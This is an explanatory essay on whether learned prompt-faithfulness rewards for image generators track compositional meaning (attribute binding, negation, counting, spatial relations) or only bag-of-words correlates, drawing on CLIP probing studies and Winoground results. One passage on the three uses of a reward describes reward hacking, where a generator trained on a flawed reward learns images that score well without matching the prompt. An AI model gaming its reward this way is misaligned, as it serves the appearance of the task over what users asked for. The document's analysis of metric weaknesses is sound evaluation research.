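# Do learned rewards for prompt faithfulness capture compositional meaning or only surface correlates?

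## What prompt-faithfulness rewards are and what compositional meaning requires

A text-to-image generator produces an image from a written description, called the prompt. Developers want to know whether each image matches its prompt, but there are far more images than people can look at. So they use a second model, called a reward model, which takes an image and a prompt and returns a number. This number should measure faithfulness, the degree to which the image satisfies everything in its prompt. Developers score video in much the same way, often by averaging the scores of individual frames.

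Take the prompt "a red cube and a blue sphere", which *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (2025) gives as its example of attribute binding, the assignment of each property to the right object. Suppose the generator returns a blue cube next to a red sphere. Every content word in the prompt has something in the picture to match it, and the picture is still wrong. Now imagine a reward that gathers evidence for each word separately and adds it up:

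score = e(red) + e(cube) + e(blue) + e(sphere)

Here e(w) is the evidence for word w anywhere in the image. No term in the sum depends on which object is red, so the swapped picture gets the same score as a correct one. Real reward models are neural networks, and nobody programmed this sum into them, so we have to test whether they behave like it. The answer matters because developers now use these scores to choose which images people see and to train image generators.

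### Meaning and structure

The sum leaves out what philosophers of language call structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) takes as its reference point the formulation that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents together determine the meaning of the whole. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* gives the example "large horse painting", which can mean a painting of a large horse or a large painting of a horse, depending on what "large" modifies, even though the words and their order are the same.

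The logician Richard Montague gave the idea a mathematical form in 1970. For every grammatical rule F that builds an expression out of parts, there is an operation G that builds its meaning out of the meanings of those parts:

m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ))

For "red cube", F puts an adjective in front of a noun, and G can simply select the things that are both red and cubes. Applied to the whole prompt, this means that there is an x that is red and a cube, and a y that is blue and a sphere. The word-by-word sum gives a weaker reading, that there is something red, a cube, something blue, and a sphere. The full reading entails the weaker one, but not the reverse. Since every faithful image contains the named parts, their presence predicts faithfulness fairly well across ordinary images and fails only on cases like the swapped picture. A surface correlate is a feature of this kind, which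 tends to accompany faithfulness but can be present without it.

Compositionality also implies that replacing a word with a synonym preserves the meaning of the whole, which philosophers call the substitution principle. If "perspires" and "sweats" mean the same, then so do "Sally perspires" and "Sally sweats", because their parts have the same meanings and are combined in the same way. The converse is a separate and more contested thesis, since "book thief" and "biblioklept" differ in structure but, on most views, not in meaning. "A blue sphere and a red cube" reorders the words of the original prompt but describes exactly the same scenes, so a reward should respond to changes in word order only when they change the meaning.

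Philosophers disagree about how far natural language is compositional. Opponents point to expressions whose meaning seems to shift with the setting or the speaker's intentions, as it does in some prompts, such as one asking for "a large dog". Another objection is that the bare definition of compositionality is too weak. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a language with no synonyms satisfies it under any arbitrary pairing of sentences with meanings, so even a lookup table would qualify. People, however, can understand new combinations of words. English speakers understand a sentence about a cauliflower-shaped spacecraft from Saturn the first time they hear it. Reward models need the same ability because users constantly write prompts that no annotator has seen.

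### Four operations

Four ways of combining words recur in the research on these rewards. For each, two prompts can share nearly all their words but require different pictures.

| Operation | Prompt | Close neighbour with another meaning | What the two have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute binding | a red cube and a blue sphere | a blue cube and a red sphere | both objects and both colours |
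| Negation | a table with no cup on it | a table with a cup on it | the table and the word "cup" |
| Counting | three dogs | four dogs | dogs, more than one |
| Spatial relations | a cat to the left of a dog | a dog to the left of a cat | both animals, side by side |

Negation differs from the other three, where the objects named in the prompt should appear in the image. A reward that checks for named objects therefore at least helps with those three, but when the prompt says "no cup", it gives an image credit for containing a cup.

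Benchmarks have covered negation less than other compositional operations. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025) describe the usual categories as entity existence, attribute binding, spatial relations, non-spatial relations such as a man holding a guitar, and numeracy. Negation is not among them, nor is it among the six tasks in *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), which are single objects, pairs of objects, counting, colour, position and attribute binding. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) do include it in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, as part of logical reasoning, which they class as an advanced skill. They also stress that real prompts combine operations. "Three white and two brown eggs" requires both counting and binding, because an image of two white and three brown eggs has the right total and colours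 but the wrong number of each.

### How each kind of reward computes its number

The simplest rewards compare two vectors. CLIP, the network behind them, is a dual encoder: one half turns an image into a vector, the other half turns a text into a vector, and neither half receives the other's input. Its training on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web pushed the vectors of true pairs together and the vectors of mismatched pairs apart. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned the comparison into a metric. With c for the text vector and v for the image vector,

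CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0), where cos(c, v) = (c · v) / (‖c‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The factor 2.5 is only for convenience. It stretches the raw cosines, which ran from roughly 0 to 0.4, to fill the range from 0 to 1. Hessel and colleagues wanted the score to grade captions for a given photograph, and people who build image generators later used it to grade images for a given prompt.

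Everything the sentence means has to fit into c, which is 512 numbers in the version Hessel and colleagues used, before it is compared with the image. Lin and colleagues warn that CLIP's text encoder can act as a "bag of words", conflating a horse eating grass with grass eating a horse. The scale also varies with image style. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, observe that a CLIPScore of 0.3 is on the low side for a realistic image and on the high side for pixel art.

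Preference-trained rewards start from a similar network and refit it to human choices. For Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, the choices came from a web application. A user typed a prompt, received two images, and picked one or declared a tie; the application then replaced the rejected image with a new one. Their reward, PickScore, is the inner product of the two CLIP vectors times a learned constant. Write s(x, y) for the score of image y under prompt x. The predicted probability that the user prefers the first of two images is

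p̂₁ = exp s(x, y₁) / (exp s(x, y₁) + exp s(x, y₂))

and training minimises the divergence between prediction and choice,

L = p₁(log p₁ − log p̂₁) + p₂(log p₂ − log p̂₂)

where (p₁, p₂) is (1, 0) if the user chose the first image and (½, ½) for a tie. When there is a clear winner y₁, the loss reduces to

L = −log σ(s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this loss for its reward, and *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) trains HPS v2 with the same objective as PickScore. The rewards differ in their networks and their data. ImageReward uses BLIP, a network that combines image and text features before producing a score. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, to predict a mean and a spread for each score instead of a single value, which allows for annotators who disagree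 or make mistakes.

The loss compares two images for the same prompt, never two prompts for the same image, so it does not directly train the network to distinguish "red cube, blue sphere" from "blue cube, red sphere". It provides some indirect training when one image in a pair happens to have its colours swapped and the user prefers the other for that reason. Kirstain and colleagues tried adding other examples from the same training batch as negatives, but the resulting score predicted preferences less accurately.

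The label also reflects image quality, often ahead of faithfulness to the prompt. Wu and colleagues told their annotators to rank an image that is clearly better in looks and fidelity above one that aligns better with the prompt, and to let alignment decide only when the two are about equally attractive. In one of their worked examples, for the prompt "a cat with two horns on its head", an image with elf ears in place of the horns ranks above a blurred and structurally broken one. Xu and colleagues similarly put fidelity and harmlessness above alignment for most tasks, where fidelity means that objects look right, with one horn on a unicorn and two legs on Spider-Man. They make an exception for an image that matches the text clearly better and is only slightly worse in other respects. Under rules like these, an attractive picture of a blue cube and a red sphere can be the correct choice for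 a prompt that asked for a red cube and a blue sphere, and a network that learns to prefer it is doing what it was trained to do.

Aesthetic predictors, which rate an image's looks, give a rough indication of how much preference labels depend on the prompt. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024) note in *ReNO* that the widely used LAION predictor does not take the prompt as input. On the test set of Wu and colleagues, an aesthetic predictor agreed with human choices 76.8% of the time, ahead of ImageReward at 74.0% and plain CLIP at 65.1%, and within seven points of HPS v2 at 83.3%. On the Pick-a-Pic test set, an aesthetic predictor scored 56.8%, the same as random guessing. The difference between the two test sets probably reflects their images. Wu and colleagues compared nine generators whose quality varied widely, along with some real photographs, and in many of those pairs the better-looking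 image must have been obvious without reading the prompt.

Question-based scores take another route and put questions about the image to a vision-language model. The most compact of them is VQAScore, from Lin and colleagues. It inserts the whole prompt t into a template, "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no.", and reads off the probability that the model assigns to one answer:

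VQAScore(i, t) = P("Yes" | i, q(t))

where i is the image and q(t) is the completed question. Using the probability and not the answer itself gives a graded score. In the authors' own model, CLIP-FlanT5, image and question influence each other inside the encoder, whereas in many popular models the image comes first and the question cannot affect how the network represents it. Either way the sentence and the picture meet before the number exists, which removes the bottleneck in CLIPScore. It does not follow that the model binds colours correctly, only that the architecture leaves it the opportunity.

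TIFA, by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, breaks the prompt up first. A language model extracts its elements and writes two questions for each, a yes/no question and one with several choices. For "a wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean" these include whether the dog is wet, what the dog is doing, and whether it is next to the ocean or in it. A separate question-answering model then discards questions whose expected answers it cannot confirm from the text. A visual question-answering model answers the remaining N from the image, and the score is the share it gets right:

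faithfulness(T, I) = (1/N) Σ 1[Aᵢ(VQA) = Aᵢ]

with Aᵢ the expected answer, Aᵢ(VQA) the model's answer, and 1[·] equal to 1 when the two agree and 0 otherwise.

DSG, the Davidsonian Scene Graph of Cho and colleagues, refines the same procedure with an idea from formal semantics. It divides the prompt into atoms, the smallest propositions that an image can make true or false. "A red cube and a blue sphere" has four: there is a cube, there is a sphere, the cube is red, and the sphere is blue. The atoms form a graph in which "the cube is red" depends on "there is a cube", so if the answer to whether there is a cube is "no", DSG cancels the question about its color. Without this step, question-answering models sometimes answer that an image contains no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle is blue. On 30 prompts, two experts judged 96.5% of DSG's questions to be atomic, compared with 78.5% of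 TIFA's.

Binding is explicit in the atoms because each colour question names its object, but averaging the answers partly obscures it. For the swapped picture, a perfect question-answering model answers yes to both object questions and no to both colour questions. The image therefore scores 0.5 even though it gets wrong exactly what the sentence's structure contributed. In a prompt with ten atoms, the same swap would lower the score by only 0.2.

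Detector-based scoring checks composition with hand-written rules. GenEval uses a detector, Mask2Former, to find and label objects, and a classifier to identify their colours. An ordinary program then compares the results with the counts, colours and positions in the prompt, so the learned models don't have to work out which colour belongs to which object. But relying on detectors limits coverage. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their method can count the people in an image but not the fingers on each hand, and that detectors trained on photographs do poorly on visually distinct art.

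Finally, there are judge models, which are general multimodal models that receive the image, the prompt and grading instructions and write out a score. Two early examples, VIEScore and GPT4-Eval, both used GPT-4 with vision, and Lin and colleagues compared them with VQAScore. Judge models have no formula beyond the instructions, so the meaning of a score depends on how the instructions are worded and how the model applies them.

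### Three uses of a reward

The first use is evaluation, in which researchers average the score over a set of prompts and rank generators by the result. The second is selection, in which a system draws N images for one prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with N = 64. In tests by Kirstain and colleagues, human raters preferred the images PickScore selected over the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time. The third is training, in which developers adjust the generator so that its images score higher, for instance by passing the reward's gradient back through it.

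A reward that relies on surface correlates does more harm in best-of-N selection than in evaluation, and the most harm in training. In evaluation, it distorts a ranking. In selection, it leads to the wrong image being picked, but only from images the generator would have made anyway. In training, it can move the generator toward images it would rarely have produced, including ones that satisfy the reward but not the prompt, a failure researchers call reward hacking.

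### A test with two sides

A reward that tracks meaning must change when the meaning changes and the wording barely does, and it must hold steady when the wording changes and the meaning does not. Let image I be faithful to prompt T. Let T′ be a close neighbour with a different meaning ("a blue cube and a red sphere") and T″ a rewording with the same meaning ("a blue sphere and a red cube", or "a red cube and a blue ball"). Then a good reward r should satisfy

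r(I, T) − r(I, T′) > |r(I, T) − r(I, T″)|

The left side is the penalty for a wrong meaning, and the right side is the shift caused by rewording alone. Researchers can also run the first half of the test by keeping T fixed and comparing the faithful image with the swapped one.

Neither half of this requirement is enough alone. A reward that dropped whenever a prompt departed from a stock phrasing would penalise T′ and so look sensitive to meaning. An aesthetic predictor would give the same score after any rewording, because it doesn't use the text. The word-by-word sum from the cube example also stays the same when the phrases swap places. It fails only when the colours swap, because its score should then change but doesn't.

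Caption pairs test whether a reward captures structure only if both captions use the same or nearly the same vocabulary. Hessel and colleagues tested CLIPScore on pairs in which the wrong caption replaced one noun phrase with a plausible alternative, such as "bicycle" with "motorcycle", and it scored the true caption higher 87.2% of the time. A bag-of-words reward could do just as well on these pairs, because the wrong caption contains a different word.

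Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning is difficult because exact synonyms are scarce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even "likely" and "probable" are not interchangeable in every sentence, and "ball" may bring to mind a toy where "sphere" suggests a solid. Some change in a reward's score under rewording is therefore acceptable. No fixed limit on that change would suit every reward, because their scales differ widely. On a large set of generated images, Kasaei and colleagues found that CLIPScore clustered between about 0.25 and 0.5, while the question-based scores clustered near 1. The inequality avoids this problem by comparing each reward's response to rewording with its response to a change of meaning.

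## What the encoders behind these rewards can represent

CLIPScore, PickScore and HPS v2 all end in the same operation, a comparison between one vector for the prompt and one for the image. Suppose that the prompt's vector is simply the sum of a vector for each word. Write w(red) for the vector of "red" and so on, and leave out "a" and "and". Then for the prompt T and its colour-swapped neighbour T′,

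c(T) = w(red) + w(cube) + w(blue) + w(sphere) = w(blue) + w(cube) + w(red) + w(sphere) = c(T′)

c(T) · v = c(T′) · v for every image vector v

Addition ignores order, so the two prompts have the same vector, and each image gets the same score for both. Expanding c(T) · v gives the word-by-word sum from the cube example, where w(red) · v is the evidence for "red". Researchers call it bag-of-words behaviour when a model treats a caption as an unordered set of concepts.

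CLIP's design does not force this behaviour. Its text encoder is a transformer, a network that receives the words in order and lets the representation of each depend on the others, so it could give the two prompts quite different vectors. Only measurement can show whether it does, and whether the image encoder's vectors differ in a way that matches.

### Binding within each vector

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, measured both on three sets of rendered images with two objects each. CLEVR contains cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. PUG:SPAR contains pairs of animals, but the left one is always blue or grass-textured and the right one is always red or stone-textured, so position reveals the attribute. They therefore made a third set, PUG:SPARE, in which any of twelve animals can appear on either side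 in any of eight colours.

In the first experiment, CLIP chose between an image's true caption and the same caption with the attributes swapped. It was right 56%, 51% and 50% of the time on the three sets, and random guessing would score 50%.

The second experiment used linear probes to look for the missing information in image vectors and caption vectors separately. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a vector from a frozen encoder, computes one weighted sum of its entries for each possible answer, and picks the answer with the largest sum. The authors trained one probe per object for each type of vector. The cube probe, for example, took the vector for a scene with a cube in it and predicted the cube's colour. No two-object combination appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe could not succeed by memorising whole scenes. For example, "brown cube and blue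 sphere" might be in the training data and "brown cube and red cylinder" in the test data.

| Image set | CLIP prefers true caption to swapped one | Probe accuracy, image vectors | Probe accuracy, text vectors | Probe accuracy by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.56 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

So each vector does record which colour belongs to which object, and CLIP's own score makes almost no use of it.

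To check that probes would fail on a real bag of words, Koishigarina and colleagues trained fresh encoders to report which colours a CLEVR scene contained, but not which object had which. Probes on these encoders reached 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text. Both figures are below CLIP's, but 0.85 is surprisingly high, because a probe on a pure bag of words would have to guess between the two colours whenever they differed and could be right only slightly more than half the time. The control text encoder must have kept a good deal of binding information that its training did not require. Some of what the probes find in CLIP's text vectors may likewise be left over from the input.

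The information declines as scenes get more crowded, more for images than for text. As the number of objects rose from two to ten, text probes stayed above 0.8 while image probes fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6. In another test, the target was one red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, so neither color nor shape alone identified it. A linear classifier on the image vectors could detect whether the sphere was present more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in the scene, but CLIP's own comparison of the image with captions stayed at chance.

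*How can embedding models bind concepts?*, a 2026 conference paper, offers an explanation of how both results can hold. According to *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, the vector of a scene is roughly a sum over objects, not over words:

v(scene) ≈ u(red, cube) + u(blue, sphere)

CLIP gives the combination its own vector, u(red, cube), which the probes detect. If this vector were just the sum of a vector for "red" and a vector for "cube", the representation would again be a bag of words. However, the rule for producing these vectors is complicated, close to memorising each combination separately. The image and text encoders have therefore learned different rules, and their vectors don't match for combinations absent from the training data.

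For a real search system, Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, compared how CLIP models ranked about a million video frames before and after small changes to 190 queries. Reducing a query to its nouns or keywords changed the ranking considerably, and then shuffling those words added comparatively little, as expected if the encoders treat a query as a bag of words. Synonyms and paraphrases changed the ranking a great deal, although they should not have, and even a full stop at the end of a query had some effect. These encoders thus have trouble with both things a good reward needs, which are sensitivity to sentence structure and stability when only the wording changes.

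### Lining up the two sides with a matrix

If the two encoders store binding in different ways, translating one into the other should help. Koishigarina and colleagues kept both encoders frozen and multiplied the text vector by a square matrix A before the comparison:

s(I, T) = v(I) · A c(T)

The matrix A starts as the identity, which changes nothing. Training adjusts it so that each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other captions in the batch, including copies of captions with words swapped. For the largest CLIP model tested, A has about 590,000 entries, compared with 428 million parameters in the encoders.

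On held-out combinations, accuracy at choosing the true caption over the swapped one rose from 0.58 to 0.95 on CLEVR, from 0.53 to 0.97 on PUG:SPAR and from 0.50 to 0.94 on PUG:SPARE. These gains also confirm the probe results. If caption vectors were only sums of word vectors, c(T) and c(T′) would be equal, and so would A c(T) and A c(T′) for any matrix A.

The gains were smaller with real photographs. The benchmarks ARO and SugarCrepe test whether a model can tell a photograph's true caption from an altered one. After training on captions from COCO, a large photograph collection, the map raised plain CLIP's accuracy from 0.62 to 0.74 on SugarCrepe's swapped captions, from 0.63 to 0.69 on ARO's attribute captions and from 0.63 to 0.82 on its relation captions. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP whose encoders other researchers had fine-tuned on swapped captions, scored 0.75, 0.71 and 0.81 on the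 same tests. The gains on ARO depended on including swapped captions in training. Without them, the map scored 0.64 on attributes and 0.59 on relations, no real improvement on plain CLIP. On the rendered sets, the map did about as well without them, presumably because an ordinary batch of such simple scenes already contains near-swaps.

The repair is also narrow. A map trained on attribute and noun swaps left accuracy on What'sUp, a test of spatial relations, at 0.31, while training on spatial captions raised it to 0.54. Accuracy at naming the main object in ImageNet photographs fell from 0.56 to 0.46. Most seriously, the map hardly worked for colour-object pairs it had not seen. On an older version of the CLEVR task that keeps some pairs, such as "brown cube", out of training, accuracy was 1.29%, compared with 94.3% when every pair appeared somewhere in the training scenes. The map therefore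 seems to have learned something more like a list of matched pairs than a general rule for putting colours and objects together.

Peng, Uselis and colleagues, in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, found that published scores mask the same weakness. Across nine CLIP backbones, accuracy on synthetic scenes fell steadily as the share of new attribute-object pairs rose. In ARO's attribute captions, the pairs in the true caption overlapped with those in COCO 79.8% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the swapped caption, so a model trained on COCO can often choose correctly by preferring the familiar pair. Only 1.2% of the items were free of such overlap. This makes binding a less certain explanation for the modest gain from 0.63 to 0.69.

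### An argument that a shared space cannot work

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that no training could remove the problem, because it lies in the geometry of the embedding space. They consider any pair of encoders that turns images and texts into vectors of length 1 and compares them by cosine. They claim that such a space cannot represent basic image content and also represent attribute binding, spatial relations or negation correctly.

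They work in a small idealised world with no more objects than the space has dimensions, and with one typical image and one text for each object. Let i(x) be the image vector for object x and t(a) the text vector for attribute a. The first step places an image of two objects. It should be close to the vectors of both objects and far from all others, so the authors choose the vector that maximises the first two similarities minus the sum of the rest. Vectors for many unrelated objects roughly cancel, which leaves

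i(x, y) = (i(x) + i(y)) / ‖i(x) + i(y)‖

The second step adds an attribute. A red car should stay close to other cars and move a little toward "red":

i(xₐ) = (1 − δ) i(x) + p t(a)

Here δ is small and p is the number that restores the length to 1. For a given δ, p depends only on the angle between i(x) and t(a). Now take two objects that suit two attributes equally well, such as a car and a ball that might each be red or black. Both get the same p for red and the same q for black, so combining the two steps gives, up to length,

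i(xₐ, y_b) = (1 − δ)(i(x) + i(y)) + p t(a) + q t(b) = i(x_b, yₐ)

An image of a red car with a black ball has the same embedding as an image of a black car with a red ball. This is the same bag-of-words sum as before, now derived for images.

For spatial relations, the authors use three images. The first shares an object's position in the frame with the second and the relation between the objects with the third, so it should be closer to both than to an image with nothing spatial in common. In their derivation, once the shared objects are taken out, the first image's similarities to the other two are equal in size and opposite in sign, so one of the requirements has to fail.

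For negation, they derive that the best vector for "not x" is the exact opposite of the vector for x. With M objects spread evenly through the space, any two have cosine −1/(M − 1). Reversing both vectors leaves that number as it was and reversing one changes its sign, so

t(not x) · t(not y) = −1/(M − 1), while t(not x) · t(y) = +1/(M − 1)

"Not a chair" therefore comes out closer to "penguin" than to "not a penguin", even though most images satisfy both negations.

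The algebra is sound, but it proves less than the paper claims. The formal requirements are inequalities. For binding, the requirement is only that the two swapped images have different vectors. The proof replaces these inequalities with a stronger assumption, that each vector sits exactly where it maximises a chosen sum of similarities. Without that assumption, an encoder can meet the binding requirement by adding to each image vector a small component that depends on the pairing, such as one for red-car and another for black-car. If the component is small enough, every strict inequality that held before still holds, and the swapped images now have different vectors. The paper models such a component as random noise, but a trained encoder could learn one that is not random. An encoder can meet the negation requirements in a similar way if all negated phrases share a direction of their own,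 which brings "not a chair" and "not a penguin" closer together.

The proof and the probes conflict, at least over what is possible. If swapped images really had identical vectors, probes could not recover colours from them at 0.95 to 0.99. Kang and colleagues also conclude that re-projecting CLIP's vectors cannot help, yet the matrix A works by re-projecting them. When they fine-tuned CLIP or trained a small network on its two output vectors, results stayed close to chance, but they tested these methods on spatial relations, where the matrix also had no effect until it was trained on spatial captions. The two papers agree about how CLIP's unmodified score behaves, and the geometric argument still helps explain that behaviour. If training mainly rewards closeness to the objects present, vectors drift toward the plain sum, and whatever encodes the pairing stays small.

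### What captions teach

CLIP learns by picking the right caption for an image from a batch. If no other caption in the batch uses the same words in a different arrangement, the words alone identify the right one, so learning which adjective goes with which noun doesn't help.

In *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025) tested this by training small CLIP models from scratch on fully controlled data. The images contain handwritten digits that vary in colour, size, thickness, rotation, swelling and fracture, and the captions list some of these properties. To find realistic settings, they annotated 100 images from CC12M, a large set of captioned web images. They then measured how often a model preferred the true caption to one with an attribute swapped between two digits, counting only cases where the model could recognise the attribute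 on both digits.

With realistic data, small models scored between 50% and 54% on all six attributes. With the best data settings, they reached 95% on colour, 91% on size and 92% on rotation, but only 62% on fracture and 66% on swelling. A larger model trained with larger batches on the best data scored above 98% on all six attributes. The larger model and batches helped much less with realistic data, reaching 74% on rotation and 65% on size but staying near 50 to 55% on the other four.

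Binding depended on several properties of the captions. It improved when more images contained two objects and more captions described both. It was best with about 3.5 attributes per object. With fewer, the model seldom had to choose between pairings of attributes and objects, and with more, the words alone were distinctive enough to identify the image. Saliency bias, the tendency to describe whatever stands out most, was the most damaging property. Binding collapsed when more than three quarters of the images had one prominent object that the caption always mentioned first. Gurung and colleagues found a prominent object in over 90% of their web sample. Adding swapped captions to realistic data raised colour binding from 50% to 77%, but better data gave 95% without them.

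These models use one vector per image, one per caption and a simple comparison, so their near-perfect scores count against the view that the geometry makes binding impossible. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, transformer models trained from scratch learned to bind pairs they had never seen, provided that training covered enough of the possible combinations. The rule they learned combines concepts more like factors in a product than terms in a sum. A product keeps the pairing, because red × cube + blue × sphere generally differs from blue × cube + red × sphere. However, the digits are very different from photographs, and nobody has retrained a full-size CLIP on captions rewritten in this way to see whether the result carries over.

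### Changing the comparison

The encoders compute a vector for every image patch and every text token, then condense these into one vector for the image and one for the text. Several groups have kept the encoders unchanged but compared the patch and token vectors instead of the two condensed ones.

Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, began with a hand-built procedure. It cuts the image into many overlapping crops and the caption into phrases, finds the best crop for each phrase, and averages:

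Sim(I, T) = (1/M) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(cropᵢ, phraseⱼ)

with M the number of phrases. They tested it on rendered scenes where two images and two captions differ only in a swap. A model gets credit for a set only if it matches both captions to the right images and both images to the right captions, which four random scores would achieve one time in six, or 16.7%. CLIP's ordinary score achieved 1.4%, and crop matching raised this to 24.9%. About four fifths of the improvement came from colour, which rose from 1.5% to 76.5%. Material rose from 0.7% to 15.7% and size only to 4.7%, while quantity fell from 3.3% to 2.5%. The best result with crop matching came from a large version of Google's SigLIP 2, whose average rose from 4.8% to 56.4%.

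This is less informative about the encoders than it looks, because splitting "a black cat and a white dog" into "black cat" and "white dog" already binds each color to its animal. Each phrase describes one object, so even a pure bag-of-words encoder could match "black cat" to a crop of a black cat. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality*, a 2025 paper with a very similar procedure, reports that the crops were essential to the gains, which fits this reading.

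The second experiment by Miranda and colleagues is a better test because it doesn't split the caption in advance. They trained a small transformer on ordinary COCO photographs to produce a matching score from the frozen patch and word vectors, then tested it on the rendered scenes. CLIP rose from 1.4% to 15.1%, and Perception Encoder, a newer dual encoder, rose from 8.5% to 30.0%. When the same transformer received only CLIP's two condensed vectors, it reached 1.2%, and retraining all of CLIP reached 1.9% at best. Retraining did raise SugarCrepe accuracy from 73.0% to 85.5% on photographs like those in the training data, but the gain did not transfer to the rendered scenes. Patch-level and word-level detail clearly helps with unfamiliar images, but 15.1% is still slightly below what random scores would get, so it is hard to say that this version of CLIP can bind.

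Kang and colleagues built a similar fix. They computed the cosine similarity between every word and every image patch, then trained a small image-recognition network on the resulting grids. Accuracy rose from 30.5% to 63.7% on What'sUp and from 63.1% to 95.7% on one set of colour swaps, but only from 41.5% to 48.6% on a negation benchmark.

*BindCLIP* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds competition between words for image patches. It computes a table of how much of each word's weight goes to each patch, with fixed row and column totals, so giving one word more weight on a patch leaves less for the others. With simpler matching, "red" and "blue" could both match the red cube without penalty.

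Accuracy rose only slightly over frozen CLIP, from 57.7% to 60.3% on ARO and by about one point each on What'sUp and SugarCrepe, where the confidence intervals included zero. On the stricter version of What'sUp, which requires the right answer for both arrangements of the same objects, the number of correct pairs rose from 4 to 17 out of 410. Replacing the table with one that kept the row and column totals but discarded which word went with which patch lowered accuracy on ARO's relation captions by 0.97 points and raised it on the attribute captions by 0.88. Despite the method's name, the table seems to help with where things are but not with which adjective belongs to which noun.

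Song and colleagues also found that a cruder method, which just adds patch-level similarity to CLIP's usual score, beat theirs on SugarCrepe overall. It won because it tends to give short captions higher scores, and many of SugarCrepe's wrong captions are longer than the right ones. Its advantage disappeared when they compared captions of equal length.

### From the encoder to the reward

These experiments tested CLIP and related models, either as released or after researchers had retrained them for composition. None tested a preference-trained reward. Preference training changes CLIP's weights, so a probe result for the original CLIP may not hold for PickScore or HPS v2.

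Training on preference data could strengthen or weaken binding. If people reject enough images with swapped colours, training on their choices might align the two encoders as the matrix A does. However, A improved ARO scores only when its training data included captions with the words swapped, which preference data lack. Training for one purpose can also worsen performance on another, as the fall in ImageNet accuracy showed, and a network that learns to reward sharpness and good lighting may use its binding information even less.

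Even rewards that combine image and text before producing a score, such as ImageReward, HPSv3 and VQAScore, may fail to use the information the image encoder provides. Koishigarina and colleagues note that LLaVA-1.5, a chat model that takes its image features from CLIP, did poorly in earlier work when searching for an object with a unique combination of features. Their linear classifier could do this task using the same CLIP encoder.

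## Matched-pair tests of attribute binding and word order

The experiments on CLIP's vectors did not settle what happens in rewards trained on human preferences. Matched pairs, which are captions or images that differ in one element of meaning, can test any of these rewards because the test requires only their scores.

The best-known collection comes from Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*. Four experts wrote captions and searched the Getty Images library for photographs to go with them, which produced 400 items. Each item has two images and two captions, and the captions use the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". Write I and I′ for the images and T and T′ for the captions, where I belongs with T and I′ belongs with T′. The model gives a score s to each of the four combinations, and three results follow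 from them:

- The text score counts an item as correct if each image gets a higher score with its own caption: s(I, T) > s(I, T′) and s(I′, T′) > s(I′, T).
- The image score counts it as correct if each caption gets a higher score with its own image: s(I, T) > s(I′, T) and s(I′, T′) > s(I, T′).
- The group score requires all four inequalities.

For a human baseline, at least ten crowd workers judged whether the caption matched the image in each combination, viewed on its own. The share who said yes was the human s. People scored 89.5% on text, 88.5% on images and 85.5% on the group score. No model that Thrush and colleagues tested in 2022 exceeded 14.5% on the group score, and CLIP got 8.0%.

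### What guessing would score

A model that assigned four random scores would pass each inequality half the time. The two inequalities in the text score involve different combinations, so they are independent and the chance of passing both is 1/4. The same is true of the image score.

It is tempting to multiply these and conclude that chance for the group score is 1/16, or about 6.3%. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) gives that figure. Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, explain why it is wrong. The text and image scores use the same four numbers, so a model that passes one is more likely to pass the other. Taken together, the four inequalities require both correct combinations to outrank both wrong ones. Four scores can fall in 4! = 24 orders, all equally likely. The two correct combinations can fill the top two places in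 2 ways and the wrong ones the bottom two in 2 ways, so

P(group) = (2 × 2) / 24 = 1/6 ≈ 16.7%

The error matters because the wrong baseline makes a model that scores 10% look better than guessing, when it is worse than guessing by the correct baseline.

### How the rewards did

In 2024, Lin and colleagues tested several of the rewards directly on Winoground and EqBen, two benchmarks with two images and two captions per item.

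| Score | Winoground text | Winoground image | Winoground group | EqBen group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 11.5 | 7.8 | 4.0 | 17.1 |
| PickScore | 23.8 | 12.5 | 6.8 | 23.6 |
| CLIPScore | 27.8 | 11.5 | 7.8 | 25.0 |
| ImageReward | 42.8 | 15.3 | 12.8 | 26.4 |
| VQAScore with InstructBLIP | 44.5 | 42.8 | 28.5 | 38.6 |
| Random scores | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

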